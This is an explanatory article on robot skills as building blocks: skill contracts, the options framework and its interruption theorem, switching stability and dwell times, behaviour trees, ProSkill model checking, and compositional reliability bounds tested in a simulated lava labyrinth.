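# Learned skills as building blocks of autonomous systems: how they are called, when they run, and what can be verified

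## What a skill is and who decides when it runs

In robotics, a skill is a reusable behaviour that runs over many time steps and starts with a single call, such as "walk to the door", "grasp the cup" or "pull over". Engineers build many robots and self-driving vehicles out of such skills and add a coordinator, which chooses which skill runs and when it stops. The coordinator can be a fixed script, a search program or a language model. If it looks ahead using a model of what each skill would change, it is usually called a planner. Much of the appeal of this design is that a team can train and test the skills one at a time. Whether confidence in the individual skills carries over to the whole machine depends largely on how much information about them reaches the coordinator.

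### Fetching a cup from a cupboard

A household robot could fetch a cup from a closed cupboard and set it on the table in five steps: drive to the cupboard, open its door, grasp the cup, drive to the table, and put the cup down. The task does not determine this division, so another team might train opening and grasping as one skill, or split the grasp into a reach and a squeeze. The five-step version uses the driving skill twice, with different destinations. Instantiating a skill means creating one particular run of it by fixing its arguments and starting it. A handoff is the moment between two runs when one skill ends and the next must start from the state left behind.

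A skill can be implemented as a hand-written controller, a motion-planning program or, most often now, a learned policy, which is a function trained to map observations, such as camera images and joint angles, to actions. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, describes a common way to obtain a policy. An expert demonstrates the task, a computer records the observations and commands, and training fits the function to those pairs. The policy receives new observations as the robot moves, so it can follow a cup that slides a little. A larger error can put the robot in situations that the demonstrations rarely covered, where further errors are more likely.

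These systems use two kinds of large pretrained model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. It can serve as the coordinator or check whether a skill succeeded, for example by determining from an image whether a door is open. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and produces robot movements, so one VLA can replace a whole set of skills. In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement as a comparison, with a language-model coordinator repeatedly calling a single VLA and a skill name as the instruction for each call.

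The coordinator usually cannot inspect a skill's inner workings. Such a skill is called a black-box skill, because the rest of the system can only call it and receive its results. A grasping policy with millions of numerical weights is a black box in practice even to the people who trained it. The coordinator can call the policy and then check whether the cup is in the gripper.

### Preconditions, postconditions and contracts

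To order the five steps, a planner needs facts much coarser than pixels, so it uses predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the world such as "the door is open". A skill's precondition is what must be true when it starts for it to have a fair chance of success. For the grasp, the robot must be at the cupboard, the door must be open and the gripper must be empty. A postcondition is what should be true after the skill succeeds. After the grasp, the robot should be holding the cup.

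In the classical notation, which Quartey sets out, the state *s* is the set of predicates that are true at the moment. Each action *A* has a list of preconditions Pre(*A*), a list Add(*A*) of predicates that it makes true and a list Del(*A*) of predicates that it makes false. The planner may use *A* if Pre(*A*) ⊆ *s*, and it then predicts the next state:

*s*′ = (*s* \ Del(*A*)) ∪ Add(*A*)

The grasp deletes "the gripper is empty" and "the cup is in the cupboard", adds "the robot holds the cup", and leaves everything else unchanged. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier actions produce, and if the last state satisfies the goal. If the owner also wants the cupboard closed again, and closing it requires an empty gripper, the same lists yield a longer plan in which the robot puts the cup down and drives back to close the cupboard, without anyone having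 to program that sequence.

These lists leave out how the robot moves. *ProSkill* (2024), a formal language for robot skills, separates the descriptive model of an action, which the planner uses, from the operational model, which specifies how to perform it. The two models can disagree, and a planner that has only the descriptive model cannot detect this.

A skill contract lists a skill's preconditions, postconditions, time limit and, where known, probability of success. *Robot Skill Language*, from the French aerospace research centre ONERA, gives a working example for a drone's take-off. The skill may start only if the software has authority over the drone, the drone is on the ground, its motion system is free and the battery is good. During the climb, the system keeps checking that the software still has authority and that the battery is not critical, and it stops the skill if either check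 fails. An outside request can also interrupt the skill. The contract lists one successful ending, with the drone in the air, and two failures, one with the drone on the ground and one with it still flying. A coordinator told only that the skill had failed would not know whether the drone was still in the air. The take-off contract has no time limit or probability of success, the two entries that matter most for calculating how reliable a sequence of skills will be.

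### The skill as a mathematical object

The standard formal model of a skill comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour through rewards. The model builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes step-by-step decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each time step, the robot takes an action in the current state of the world. The world then moves to a new state, and the robot receives a number called the reward. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards multiplied by higher powers of a discount factor between 0 and 1.

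Every action in an MDP lasts exactly one step, so a skill that takes several steps, such as grasping a cup, cannot be a single action. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) represents such a skill as an option, a triple ⟨*I*, π, β⟩. The start set *I* contains the states in which the option can start. The policy π selects actions while the option runs. After each action, the stopping rule β gives the probability β(*s*) that the option ends in the new state *s*. If it does not end, the policy selects another action. For the grasp, *I* might contain the states with an open door and a cup within reach, and β might be 1 once the fingers hold the cup or the cup has fallen out of reach, and 0 elsewhere.

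A time limit does not fit this definition, because β depends only on the current state. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allowed semi-Markov options, whose policy and stopping rule may depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

Quartey points out that a skill may end because it worked, because its time ran out or because something went wrong, so the end of a run does not establish that the postcondition holds. Handoffs are also stricter in the formal model than on many robots. If an option *a* ends outside the start set of the next option *b*, the sequence "*a*, then *b*" ends without running *b*. If a door sticks half-way, for example, the sequence would end there, but a robot with no check at that point starts the grasp anyway.

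### What atomic treatment gains and hides

A coordinator can treat each option as a single long action, and then needs only the probability of each end state and of each duration. Sutton and colleagues observed that earlier theory handled extended actions as "indivisible and unknown units". A coordinator that treats a skill as atomic does the same, reasoning about the call and its result and ignoring everything in between. A black-box skill gives the coordinator even less information. In *SkillWrapper* (2025), the robot begins without the skill's start set or stopping rule and can observe only whether a run succeeded or failed.

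The driving skill can be reused for any errand in the house, and a better grasping policy can replace the old one without changes elsewhere, as long as the contract still holds. Engineers can test the grasp a thousand times without driving the robot anywhere. Skills also make plans shorter. If the cup task takes a minute at ten motor commands a second, a planner that chooses each command has to make 600 choices, compared with five if it chooses among skills. With ten candidates at each choice, there are 10^600 possible sequences of commands, compared with 100,000 sequences of skills.

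Describing a skill by its final state leaves out what happens while it runs. The arm can knock over a glass on its way to the cup, and "the robot holds the cup" is still true at the end. Quartey notes that a goal about the final state cannot express every requirement that applies before that state is reached, and describes temporal logic, a notation for conditions such as "avoid this region until arrival". Such a condition helps only if some component evaluates it while the arm is moving.

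The description also omits the exact starting state. "The door is open" is true of a door at ninety degrees and, in many systems, of a door at forty, where the arm may not fit through the gap. Jiang and colleagues define this problem using two sets. *W* is the set of starting situations from which a policy succeeds with at least some chosen high probability, and *A* is the set in which it applies according to its description. The coordinator can consult only *A*. If *A* includes situations outside *W*, the coordinator may call the skill where it is not reliable. If *A* is much smaller than *W*, the coordinator misses many situations in which the skill would probably succeed.

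Jiang and colleagues also measured how the missing information affects success. In simulated manipulation tasks, one language-model agent built a library with several learned policies per skill. It described the assumption behind each policy's training, the states expected at handoffs, the range of demonstrated starts and the results of test runs. A second agent acted as coordinator and chose the policy, its arguments, its running time and its stopping conditions. The researchers then hid the descriptions and left only skill names, anonymous labels and the format of the calls. With the same policies, success fell from 50% to 20% when objects stood in new places, from 92.5% to 65% when a task began or ended part-way, and from 8 of 16 to 2 of 16 on new combinations of skills. The samples are small, with one run per case, but success fell in all three sets. Even with full descriptions, half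 the new combinations failed. In a peg-insertion task, the test results steered the coordinator towards the wrong policy for shifted objects, because the tests had begun only from demonstrated starting states. The full system succeeded in 1 case of 8, while a version without the tests succeeded in all 8.

Shared resources are easy to overlook because each skill works well alone. Driving moves the robot's base, while grasping needs the base to stay still. A planner that does not account for resources is therefore safe only while it runs one skill at a time. ONERA handles such conflicts by making resources part of the contract. Take-off marks the motion system as used when it starts, and a skill that requires a free motion system cannot begin until take-off releases it.

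### From Shakey to current skill libraries

The arrangement is more than fifty years old. Between 1966 and 1972 the Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera that could push boxes from room to room. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes a system of five levels, with a library of "Intermediate-Level Actions" such as PUSH and GO TO in the middle. Above it, a planner called STRIPS produced a sequence of preprogrammed actions (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), and a program called PLANEX started the actions and monitored them. Before each step, PLANEX looked for the latest point in the plan whose conditions held in the robot's model of the world, and continued from there (Fikes, 1971, *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*). In Fikes's example, the robot repeats a drive after bumping into an unknown box, skips a push because two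 boxes are already together, and needs a new plan when a door turns out to be closed. Current libraries use the same loop with learned policies. In *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026), a standard planner picks a skill, the skill runs until its intended effects appear to hold or it has to stop, and the planner plans again. The policy generates both the movements and the estimates of those effects. Quartey, whose dissertation includes this method, cautions that the estimates are predictions, not independent measurements of success.

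### Testing, statistics and proof

Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements. Testing runs the system in chosen situations and compares the outcome with the requirements. Statistical verification runs the system many times, often in simulation, in situations drawn from a stated distribution, and bounds the probability of failure. Formal proof uses logic to show that a requirement holds in every case a mathematical model allows.

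If a robot makes 300 independent grasps without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, provided that later grasps come from the same range of situations. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, argue that autonomous systems meet too many kinds of situations to test exhaustively, and that for many complex systems a proof has to be about a model rather than the system itself. If the model wrongly assumes that every grasp ends with the cup in the gripper, what the proof shows may not hold for the real robot. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, hold that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. For a skill, that context includes whatever ran before it, so a thousand good grasps through a wide-open door are weak evidence about grasps through a door that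 the previous skill opened only forty degrees.

### Four questions for any system built from skills

For each skill, the coordinator may have a name alone, a list of preconditions and effects, or a full contract with test results.

A script's next line, a planner's search, a language model's choice or an event in the world can trigger a skill. It matters a great deal whether any component first checks the actual state against the skill's preconditions.

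Under call-and-return, a skill runs until it ends by itself or its time runs out. Interruption means stopping it earlier because another choice now looks better or safer. Sutton and colleagues proved that interrupting a skill can improve on the original plan.

PLANEX checked its conditions between actions, whereas the conditions in ONERA's take-off contract apply throughout the climb. A system also needs a way to respond when a check finds a problem. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects when a vehicle is braking more weakly than it should. The monitor alone cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier from then on, keep to less hazardous conditions or stop.

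## Running a skill to its end or interrupting it: the options framework

Suppose a robot is driving to a cupboard to fetch a cup when someone puts the cup on a table beside the robot. Under call-and-return, the robot keeps driving because the coordinator chooses a new skill only when the current one ends. A coordinator that may interrupt skills can stop the robot at the table, but it can also change course so often that the robot finishes nothing. In some machines, switching between two good controllers makes the motion grow without limit. Sutton and colleagues showed when interruption is guaranteed to do no harm on average, starting from the value of a skill whose duration is uncertain.

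### The value of a skill with an uncertain duration

Suppose the coordinator starts option *o* in state *s*, and the option runs for *k* steps, where *k* depends partly on chance. The first part of the option's value is the expected reward during the run, discounted back to the start:

*R*(*s*, *o*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γ^(*k*−1) *r*ₖ]

Here γ is the discount factor and *r*₁ is the reward after the first step. The second part is what the robot can expect after the option ends. Let *P*(*s*′, *k*) be the probability that the option ends in state *s*′ after exactly *k* steps, and let *V*(*s*′) be the value of *s*′ under the coordinator's policy. Then the value of starting the option is

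*Q*(*s*, *o*) = *R*(*s*, *o*) + Σ *P*(*s*′, *k*) γ^*k* *V*(*s*′)

where the sum runs over all end states and durations. *V*(*s*) is in turn the average of *Q*(*s*, *o*) over the options available in *s*, weighted by how often the coordinator chooses each one.

For example, a quick grasp succeeds after 10 steps with probability 0.8 and otherwise drops the cup after 30 steps. A careful grasp always takes 20 steps and succeeds with probability 0.95. Holding the cup is worth 100, having dropped it is worth 20, and there is no reward along the way. With γ = 0.99, the quick grasp is worth about 75.3 and the careful one about 78.5. With γ = 0.95, the quick grasp is worth about 48.8 and the careful one about 34.4, so the coordinator chooses the quick grasp even though it drops the cup four times as often. The discount factor here determines how much reliability the robot gives up for speed.

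Sutton and colleagues showed that any MDP with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, forms a semi-Markov decision process. Standard planning methods for such processes already existed, and they converge on the best policy that uses only the given options. If the option models are correct, a robot that follows the plan achieves the value that the planner computed.

Sutton and colleagues illustrated the speedup with a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where each step went in the intended direction only two times in three. The planner worked backwards in rounds from a goal in one of the hallways. With single steps, most cells still had no useful value after two rounds. With ready-made options for walking to a room's hallways, two rounds were enough to find an optimal policy for the whole grid. When the researchers moved the goal to the middle of a room, the planner needed single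 steps as well as the hallway options to solve the task.

### The interruption theorem

A coordinator that has computed *Q* can use it again while a skill is running. In each new state *s*, continuing with the current option *o* is worth *Q*(*s*, *o*), and choosing afresh is worth *V*(*s*). The interruption rule is to stop the option when

*Q*(*s*, *o*) < *V*(*s*)

and then choose the next option in the usual way. The theorem holds for any MDP, any set of options and any policy that chooses among them on the basis of the current state. A coordinator that adds the rule to its policy has at least as high an expected value in every starting state as before. The value is strictly higher wherever there is some chance of reaching an interruption. The original policy does not have to be optimal, and the coordinator may pass over some of the opportunities to interrupt. For semi-Markov options, such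 as those with a time limit, *Q* has to take the history of the run into account.

The proof begins with a coordinator that applies the rule to only one option and then returns to its old policy. Runs that never reach an interruption have the same probabilities and rewards as before. In a run that does reach one, the old behaviour was worth *Q*(*s*, *o*) from that point and the new behaviour is worth *V*(*s*), which is larger. Applying the rule once therefore cannot lower the expected value. *V*(*s*) is still calculated with the old behaviour from the next option onwards, so the same argument applies to that option and each later one. Repeating the replacement never lowers the value, and in the limit it gives the value of a coordinator that always applies the rule.

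Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a navigation task on a flat surface. The simulated robot moved 0.01 units per step in any direction and had to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. It had seven controllers, each of which went straight to one landmark and worked only within a circle around it. The best route under call-and-return ran from landmark to landmark and took 600 steps. With interruption, the robot turned towards the next landmark as soon as switching had a higher value than continuing, so it cut the corners and arrived in 474 steps. The shortest possible route, planned without the controllers, took 425. Interruption removed 126 of the 175 extra steps, and the robot only had to compare values that the planner had already computed.

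In a second example, a controller had to move a mass along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brought the mass to rest at 1, and the other brought it to rest at 2 from any position beyond 0.5. Under call-and-return, the mass had to slow almost to a halt in the middle, and the trip took more than 200 steps. With interruption, the second option took over while the mass was still moving, and the trip took 121 steps.

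### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee depends on exact values. When a robot halfway between two equally good doors steps towards the left one, that door becomes the better choice, and with exact values the robot keeps going. If the estimates fluctuate from one camera image to the next, the right door may look better a moment later, and the robot can turn back and forth between the doors. If no estimate is wrong by more than *e*, the coordinator can restore the guarantee by interrupting only when choosing afresh looks better by more than 2*e*. Choosing afresh is then truly better, and the theorem still holds if the coordinator doesn't interrupt in closer cases. However, engineers rarely have a reliable *e* for values that a neural network has learned.

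The theorem also assumes that switching skills carries no penalty, but a real robot arm may have to brake, release an object or load another program before the next skill can start. If each interruption lowers the return by *c*, the coordinator should stop a skill only when *V*(*s*) − *c* is greater than *Q*(*s*, *o*). In the moving-mass example, the state includes the velocity, so the values already account for the effort of changing speed. A model that records only positions would leave that effort out.

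Interruption can also make the handoff between skills less reliable. In the example of the mass, the controllers could be switched mid-motion because the second was a formula that worked at any speed. A grasping policy trained on demonstrations that began with the arm at rest may be unreliable when the arm is moving. A formal start set that excludes such states would prevent the coordinator from choosing the grasp there, but a black-box skill comes without one. Under call-and-return, a team can test the next skill from the limited range of states in which the previous skill usually ends. Interruption is harder to test because the handoff can happen in any state along the way.

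Finally, the theorem is about expected reward, so it covers safety only as far as the reward does. In the landmark task, the reward only subtracted one point per step. Suppose an engineer had placed the landmarks so that the straight lines between them avoided a stairwell, but had left the stairwell out of the reward. The interrupted route might then cut across the stairwell and still count as better under the theorem. Adding a penalty helps, but a rare accident may barely change the average. If a collision subtracts 1,000 points, a 1-in-10,000 chance of one lowers the expected reward by only 0.1, so a shortcut that saves a single step still has the higher expected reward. A requirement that the robot never enter the stairwell needs a separate check that no saving in time can outweigh.

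### Two stable controllers that fail together

Control engineers study switching from another direction. They ask whether a machine settles down, and they call a controller stable if it brings every small disturbance back towards zero. One might expect that switching between two stable controllers is always stable too. A standard counterexample uses two errors, *x* and *y*, which should both go to zero. The two controllers change the errors according to these matrices:

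*A* = [[−0.1, 1], [−10, −0.1]]

*B* = [[−0.1, 10], [−1, −0.1]]

Under *A*, for instance, *x* changes at the rate −0.1*x* + *y* and *y* at the rate −10*x* − 0.1*y*. The point (*x*, *y*) circles the origin clockwise on an ellipse about 3.16 times as tall as it is wide. The two −0.1 entries shrink the ellipse by about 18% per turn, so the point spirals in to zero. Under *B* it does the same on an ellipse that lies on its side. Each controller alone is stable, although the point's distance from the origin roughly triples in one quarter turn and falls again in the next.

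Now a coordinator uses *A* in the second and fourth quadrants and *B* in the first and third. Starting from (1, 0), *A* carries the point down through the fourth quadrant along its tall ellipse to about (0, −3). *B* then carries it along its wide ellipse to about (−9, 0). The coordinator always uses the controller that is moving the point outwards and switches just before that controller would bring it back. The point's distance from the origin grows about threefold per quarter turn and 82-fold per full turn, which takes about two seconds if time is in seconds. With the opposite assignment, the distance shrinks to about 30% of its previous value every quarter turn. Both systems have the same controllers and switching lines, so they could not be told apart by testing each controller alone.

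The example does not contradict the interruption theorem. If the reward penalised distance from the origin and the values were exact, the theorem's rule would never make the behaviour worse than running one controller throughout. The harmful coordinator does not use that rule and switches based only on the quadrant. Many real switching rules similarly apply thresholds to a few measurements without estimating what will follow.

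One way to rule out such failures is to find a common Lyapunov function, a single measure of energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and decreasing under every controller. If one exists, the system is stable however the coordinator switches, so *A* and *B* cannot have one. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, also report the converse for linear controllers, that a system stable under all possible switching has a common Lyapunov function. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) shows that a system can be stable under every repeating schedule but unstable under an irregular one, so testing only repeating schedules cannot establish stability in general.

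### A minimum time between switches

The usual remedy is a minimum dwell time, which is how long a controller must run before the coordinator may switch again. If all the controllers are linear and stable, a long enough dwell time always makes the switched system stable, because each controller removes more energy than the switch can add.

Over a run of *t* seconds, controller *A* or *B* multiplies the distance from the origin by at most √10 × e^(−0.1*t*). This factor falls below 1 when *t* exceeds about 11.5 seconds, or nearly six full turns. With a dwell time longer than that, no order or timing of switches can make the errors grow in the long run. The figure is close to the true limit, since a coordinator that switches after every 23 quarter turns, or 11.4 seconds, can still make the distance grow by almost 1% per switch. Some faster schedules are harmless. If each controller always runs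 for exactly half a turn, the distance falls by about 10% every time, although the switches are only a second apart. A dwell time rules out such schedules, but it is easy to enforce.

It also delays the response to an emergency. A robot that has to keep its current controller for 11.5 seconds cannot react to a child who steps in front of it. Lin and Antsaklis describe a looser condition, the average dwell time. If *N*(*t*) is the number of switches up to time *t*, the condition is

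*N*(*t*) ≤ *N*₀ + *t*/τ

where τ is the average dwell time and *N*₀ allows for a limited number of quick switches. Stability again follows if τ is long enough. A coordinator could keep this allowance for urgent interruptions and make its routine changes slowly, but the errors may grow for a while after a burst of quick switches. The theorem promises only that they die out eventually.

The figure of 11.5 seconds comes directly from the entries of *A* and *B*, which are known matrices, not learned policies. Nobody has comparable numbers for a neural network that turns camera images into arm movements. Engineers can estimate a waiting time for such a policy by measuring how long it takes to settle after a handoff, but the estimate is based only on the cases they tested.

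### Behaviour trees

Few robots calculate a value at every step. A common and simpler way to interrupt skills is a behaviour tree, which game developers first used to control characters. The program sends a signal called a tick from the root of the tree, often many times a second. Each condition the tick reaches reports success or failure, and each skill reports success, failure or that it is still running. A sequence node ticks its children in order and moves on to the next only after a success, while a fallback node moves on only after a failure. A parallel node ticks several children at once.

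For the cup, the tree could start with a fallback that checks whether the robot is holding the cup. If it is not, the tick moves to a sequence that first checks whether the door is open, running the opening skill if it is not, and then runs the grasp. If the door swings half shut during the grasp, the door check fails on the next tick and the opening skill starts. The tick no longer reaches the grasp, so the program stops the grasp. Once the robot holds the cup, the first check succeeds and the tree doesn't check the door. If the checks were in a different order, the robot could return to the cupboard when the door closed later, even with the cup already in its gripper.

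This interruption depends only on conditions, so the interruption theorem does not cover it. When the door swings shut, the arm may still be inside the cupboard, and the opening skill then starts from a position its designers never considered. The tree prevents this only if someone has added a condition that the arm is clear. Noisy measurements can also make the robot alternate between opening and grasping from tick to tick, for example if the tree treats a door as open at forty degrees and the measurement of a door near that angle wavers by two degrees. Programmers can set two thresholds, so that a door counts as open above fifty degrees and as closed again only below forty. They can also require each skill to run for a minimum time, called a dwell time, but this needs a clock, and *ProSkill* criticises behaviour trees for having no explicit representation of time. It also objects that the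 safety and robustness checks proposed for them rely mostly on ad hoc procedures, without an equivalent formal model.

### Parallel skills with time limits in ProSkill

ProSkill's skill contracts resemble ONERA's but add an interval for the skill's duration. Take-off, for example, must last between one and three seconds. A translator automatically turns the whole program into a formal model in the Fiacre language. A model checker then tests properties of this model by exploring every state the model can reach.

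The demonstration was a drone survey flight expected to last 60 to 120 seconds. The program starts the drone, waits until its position estimate is valid and takes off to three metres. Two branches then run in parallel. One operates the camera, while the other flies the drone to a first waypoint, waits two seconds, flies it to a second waypoint and interrupts the camera. The drone then lands and shuts down. A separate monitoring skill runs from the start and, if the battery becomes critical, makes the drone descend at ten centimetres per second.

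Parallel skills are hard to test because the outcome depends on when events happen. The battery can become critical during take-off, between waypoints or just as the camera stops. The model checker covers all these cases. It allows each skill to end at any time within its interval and in any way its contract lists, and it allows battery changes, position errors and interruptions at any moment. For this one mission, with six basic skills, building the set of reachable states took 112 hours and 17 minutes. The set contained about 1.5 billion state classes and 23 billion transitions.

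The standard checks determine whether each skill can run, succeed, fail and be interrupted, whether any variable can change in a forbidden way, and whether the mission can exceed its time limits. In this program, they showed that the conditions monitored during landing could never fail, and that the mission could last longer than 120 seconds because the wait for a valid position has no limit. A series of successful flights might never have revealed this possible overrun. Programmers can also add their own checks, for example to verify that a landing command always follows within one unit of time if the battery becomes critical in flight.

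Such a proof covers only the properties that someone chose to check. The program printed in an earlier version of *ProSkill* calls the landing skill only if the last flight to a waypoint succeeded. If that flight fails, the program reports a failed mission, and the drone may stay in the air until the battery monitor brings it down. None of the standard checks tests whether a failed mission ends on the ground. The check on the landing command also cannot show whether the battery would last through the descent. Descending from the second waypoint, four metres up, takes 40 seconds at ten centimetres per second, but the model records the battery only as good, low or critical.

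ProSkill also leaves out probabilities. The model checker can show that take-off may fail, but not how often. It does not handle decimal numbers, and it reduces the position estimate to three levels: valid, coarse and invalid. Finer levels would add states to a calculation that already took more than four days.

The drone runs the same formal model that the checker examines, which removes a common source of error, differences between the verified model and the running program. An engine executes the model at 100 steps per second, checks the conditions and detects skills that finish too early or too late. In several flights the drone behaved as expected and landed when its battery became critical. A team could replace the camera skill with a learned policy without changing the proof, but the proof assumes that the policy always ends within its time interval and in one of the listed ways. If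 the policy runs too long, the engine can report the error, but by then the drone is in a situation that the proof did not cover.

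## Calculating the reliability of a chain of skills: the labyrinth experiments

If a robot has to succeed at least 95 times in 100, its designers need a success probability for each skill and a way to combine these probabilities, neither of which ProSkill provides. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for skills learned by reinforcement learning, and *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extended it to agents that see only camera images. Their main test is a simulated labyrinth in which some rooms contain lava, and touching the lava ends the attempt. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach a goal in the bottom left corner with a probability of at least 0.95. It has twelve skills, each for crossing one room in one direction.

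### Entry sets, exit sets and composability

Each skill is an option with a start set, called the entry set *I*, an exit set *F* and a time limit *T*. It runs under call-and-return until it reaches *F* or *T* steps have passed. The designer fixes all three before training, so the system only has to learn the policy. A skill meets a target *p* if, from every state in *I*, it reaches *F* within *T* steps with probability at least *p*.

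The sets must also fit together. Neary and colleagues call a collection of skills composable if, for every pair of skills *i* and *j*,

*F*ᵢ ⊆ *I*ⱼ or *F*ᵢ ∩ *I*ⱼ = ∅

That is, skill *j* can start either from every state in which skill *i* can end successfully or from none of them. Suppose a door-opening skill counts as successful at any angle from 40 to 90 degrees, but a grasping skill can start only from 60 degrees upwards. The grasp can then start from only some of the angles at which opening succeeds, so the skills are not composable. The designer could require the opening skill to reach 60 degrees, which makes opening harder to learn, or train the grasp to work from 40 degrees, which makes grasping harder. In the labyrinth, the designers avoided the problem by placing matching entry and exit sets where one skill takes over from another.

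When skills are composable, the same skills are available everywhere in a skill's exit set, so the coordinator does not need to know exactly where in that set the skill stopped. Neary and colleagues therefore merge all states from which the same skills can start. This reduces the labyrinth's 1,600 combinations of position and direction to about a dozen states in a high-level model. In this model, calling skill *c* leads to one particular next state with probability *p*_c and otherwise to a failure state. No skill leads out of the failure state.

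### A lower bound for the whole task

The central theorem assumes that every skill *c* succeeds with probability at least *p*_c from every state in its entry set. Then, for any rule by which the coordinator chooses skills in the high-level model,

P(the agent reaches the goal in the full environment) ≥ P(the high-level model reaches its goal)

The proof follows one route at a time. The agent begins in the entry set of the first skill, so it completes that skill with probability at least *p*₁. Composability guarantees that it is then in the entry set of the second skill. From any state in that set, the second skill succeeds with probability at least *p*₂, so the agent completes both with probability at least *p*₁*p*₂. Repeating this step gives a lower bound for the whole route. If the coordinator sometimes chooses at random, several routes may lead to the goal. Each run follows only one route,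 so the bounds for the separate routes can be added.

Under the model, a fixed chain of *n* skills therefore succeeds with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. Five skills with success rates of 0.99 give 0.951, just above the labyrinth's target. Ten give 0.904 and twenty give 0.818. To reach 0.95 with twenty skills, each needs a success rate of about 0.9974. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same kind of product for planning, choosing the arguments of all the skills in a sequence together to maximize it.

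The theorem does not need the usual assumption for multiplying probabilities, that the events are independent, because each *p* must hold from every possible starting state, including the awkward ones that earlier skills may leave behind. The state must include everything that affects the next skill. If a wet floor makes every skill less reliable, each *p* must hold on a wet floor too, so testing on dry floors alone would not be enough.

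### From one target to a target for each skill

The same model can run in the opposite direction, from a requirement on the whole to requirements on the parts. Neary and colleagues look for the smallest skill targets that make 0.95 possible. They introduce a second set of unknowns, *x*(*s*, *c*), which is the expected number of times the coordinator calls skill *c* in state *s*. The problem is to minimise the sum of all the *p*_c while satisfying, in every state *s* except the goal and the failure state,

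Σ *x*(*s*, *c*) = start(*s*) + Σ *x*(*s*′, *c*′) *p*_c′

Here start(*s*) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for the others, and the sum on the right covers every skill *c*′ that leads from some state *s*′ to *s*. The equation sets the expected number of calls in a state equal to the expected number of arrivals there. In a chain, the coordinator calls the first skill once, the second *p*₁ times on average and the third *p*₁*p*₂ times. Another constraint requires at least 0.95 expected arrivals at the goal. The problem is bilinear because it multiplies the unknowns *x* by the unknowns *p*. Neary and colleagues solve it with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that finds the best solution overall.

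Because the program minimises the sum of the targets, any skill that the plan does not use gets a target of 0. For any given route, the sum is smallest when every skill on it has the same target. A four-skill route needs 0.987 from each skill, for a sum of 3.95, while a five-skill route needs 0.990 from each, for a sum of 4.95. Before any training, the program has no information about which rooms are hard, so it selects the route with the smallest sum, which is the one with the fewest skills, even if it leads through lava.

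Training supplies that information in a loop. The program sets the targets, and the system trains the skill furthest below its target for 50,000 steps. It then runs the skill 300 times from starting states drawn at random from the entry set, and the measured success rate becomes a lower limit on the skill's target in the next round. Once a skill has trained for 500,000 steps, the maximum allowed, its latest rate also becomes an upper limit. The loop ends when the predicted success of the whole task reaches 0.95 or when no set of targets can satisfy the constraints. In the second case, the designer can accept a lower target, allow more training or divide the task differently.

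### The runs in the labyrinth

In the basic version, the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and each action has a 10% chance of producing the effect of a different one. The program first chose the four-skill route straight down through the lava rooms. After 600,000 training steps, two of the skills had targets of 1.0, and the other two, including the one for the upper lava room, had targets of 0.97. The program may have already measured the two skills with targets of 1.0 at about that level and divided the remaining requirement equally between the other two, since 0.975 multiplied by itself is about 0.95.

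The lava-room skill used up its budget with a measured success rate of 0.88, which would have limited the route to 0.88 even if the other three skills never failed. After about 800,000 steps in total, the program switched to a five-skill route around the lava, with a target of 0.99 for each skill, and the system trained those skills until the success rate of the whole route exceeded 0.95. Three of the twelve skills kept a target of 0 and received no training. Neary and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The lava-room skill reached about 0.8 in some runs and never learned to cross in others. Every run met the overall target by 1.4 million steps.

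Random slips alone cannot explain the limit of 0.88, although Neary and colleagues attribute it to them. In their camera-only experiment, the lava-room skill reached 0.94 even though the agent received a 140 × 140 pixel image of its surroundings instead of its exact position. An agent that knows its position could in principle do at least as well. The training method may have contributed, because it discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. With that discount, a route that saves ten steps but fails almost one time in ten is worth as much as a slower, perfectly safe one. The upper limit in the program therefore reflects what this training achieved within its budget, and a good route may be abandoned because its skill was trained badly.

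With the lava-room skill's success probability at 0.94, the model predicted 0.91 for the camera-only agent's whole route, four percentage points below the requirement. The program again switched to the five-skill route. The prediction combined separate measurements of image-based neural networks and was precise enough to reveal the shortfall.

The system needed fewer than 2 million training steps to meet the target in the basic labyrinth, compared with about 30 million for a single policy trained on the whole task. Neary and colleagues call this "not a fair comparison", because the designer had given their system the entry and exit sets, which mark useful intermediate points that the single policy had to discover. The step counts also leave out the test runs. Dividing a task does not always give a higher success rate. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*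 (2026), a single policy for picking up an object succeeded in 91% of runs on average and a chain of three skills in 86%. However, the single policy varied more between training seeds, and its worst seed never succeeded, while the worst chain succeeded in 67% of runs.

Neary and colleagues also built a continuous version in the game engine Unity, where the agent rolls a ball by applying forces of up to one newton. A skill could start or end with the ball within half a metre of a marked point and moving no faster than half a metre per second. The system again began with the lava route and switched to the detour. It met the target after 450,000 steps, while a single policy had not met it after more than 13 million.

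### Reusing skills in new labyrinths

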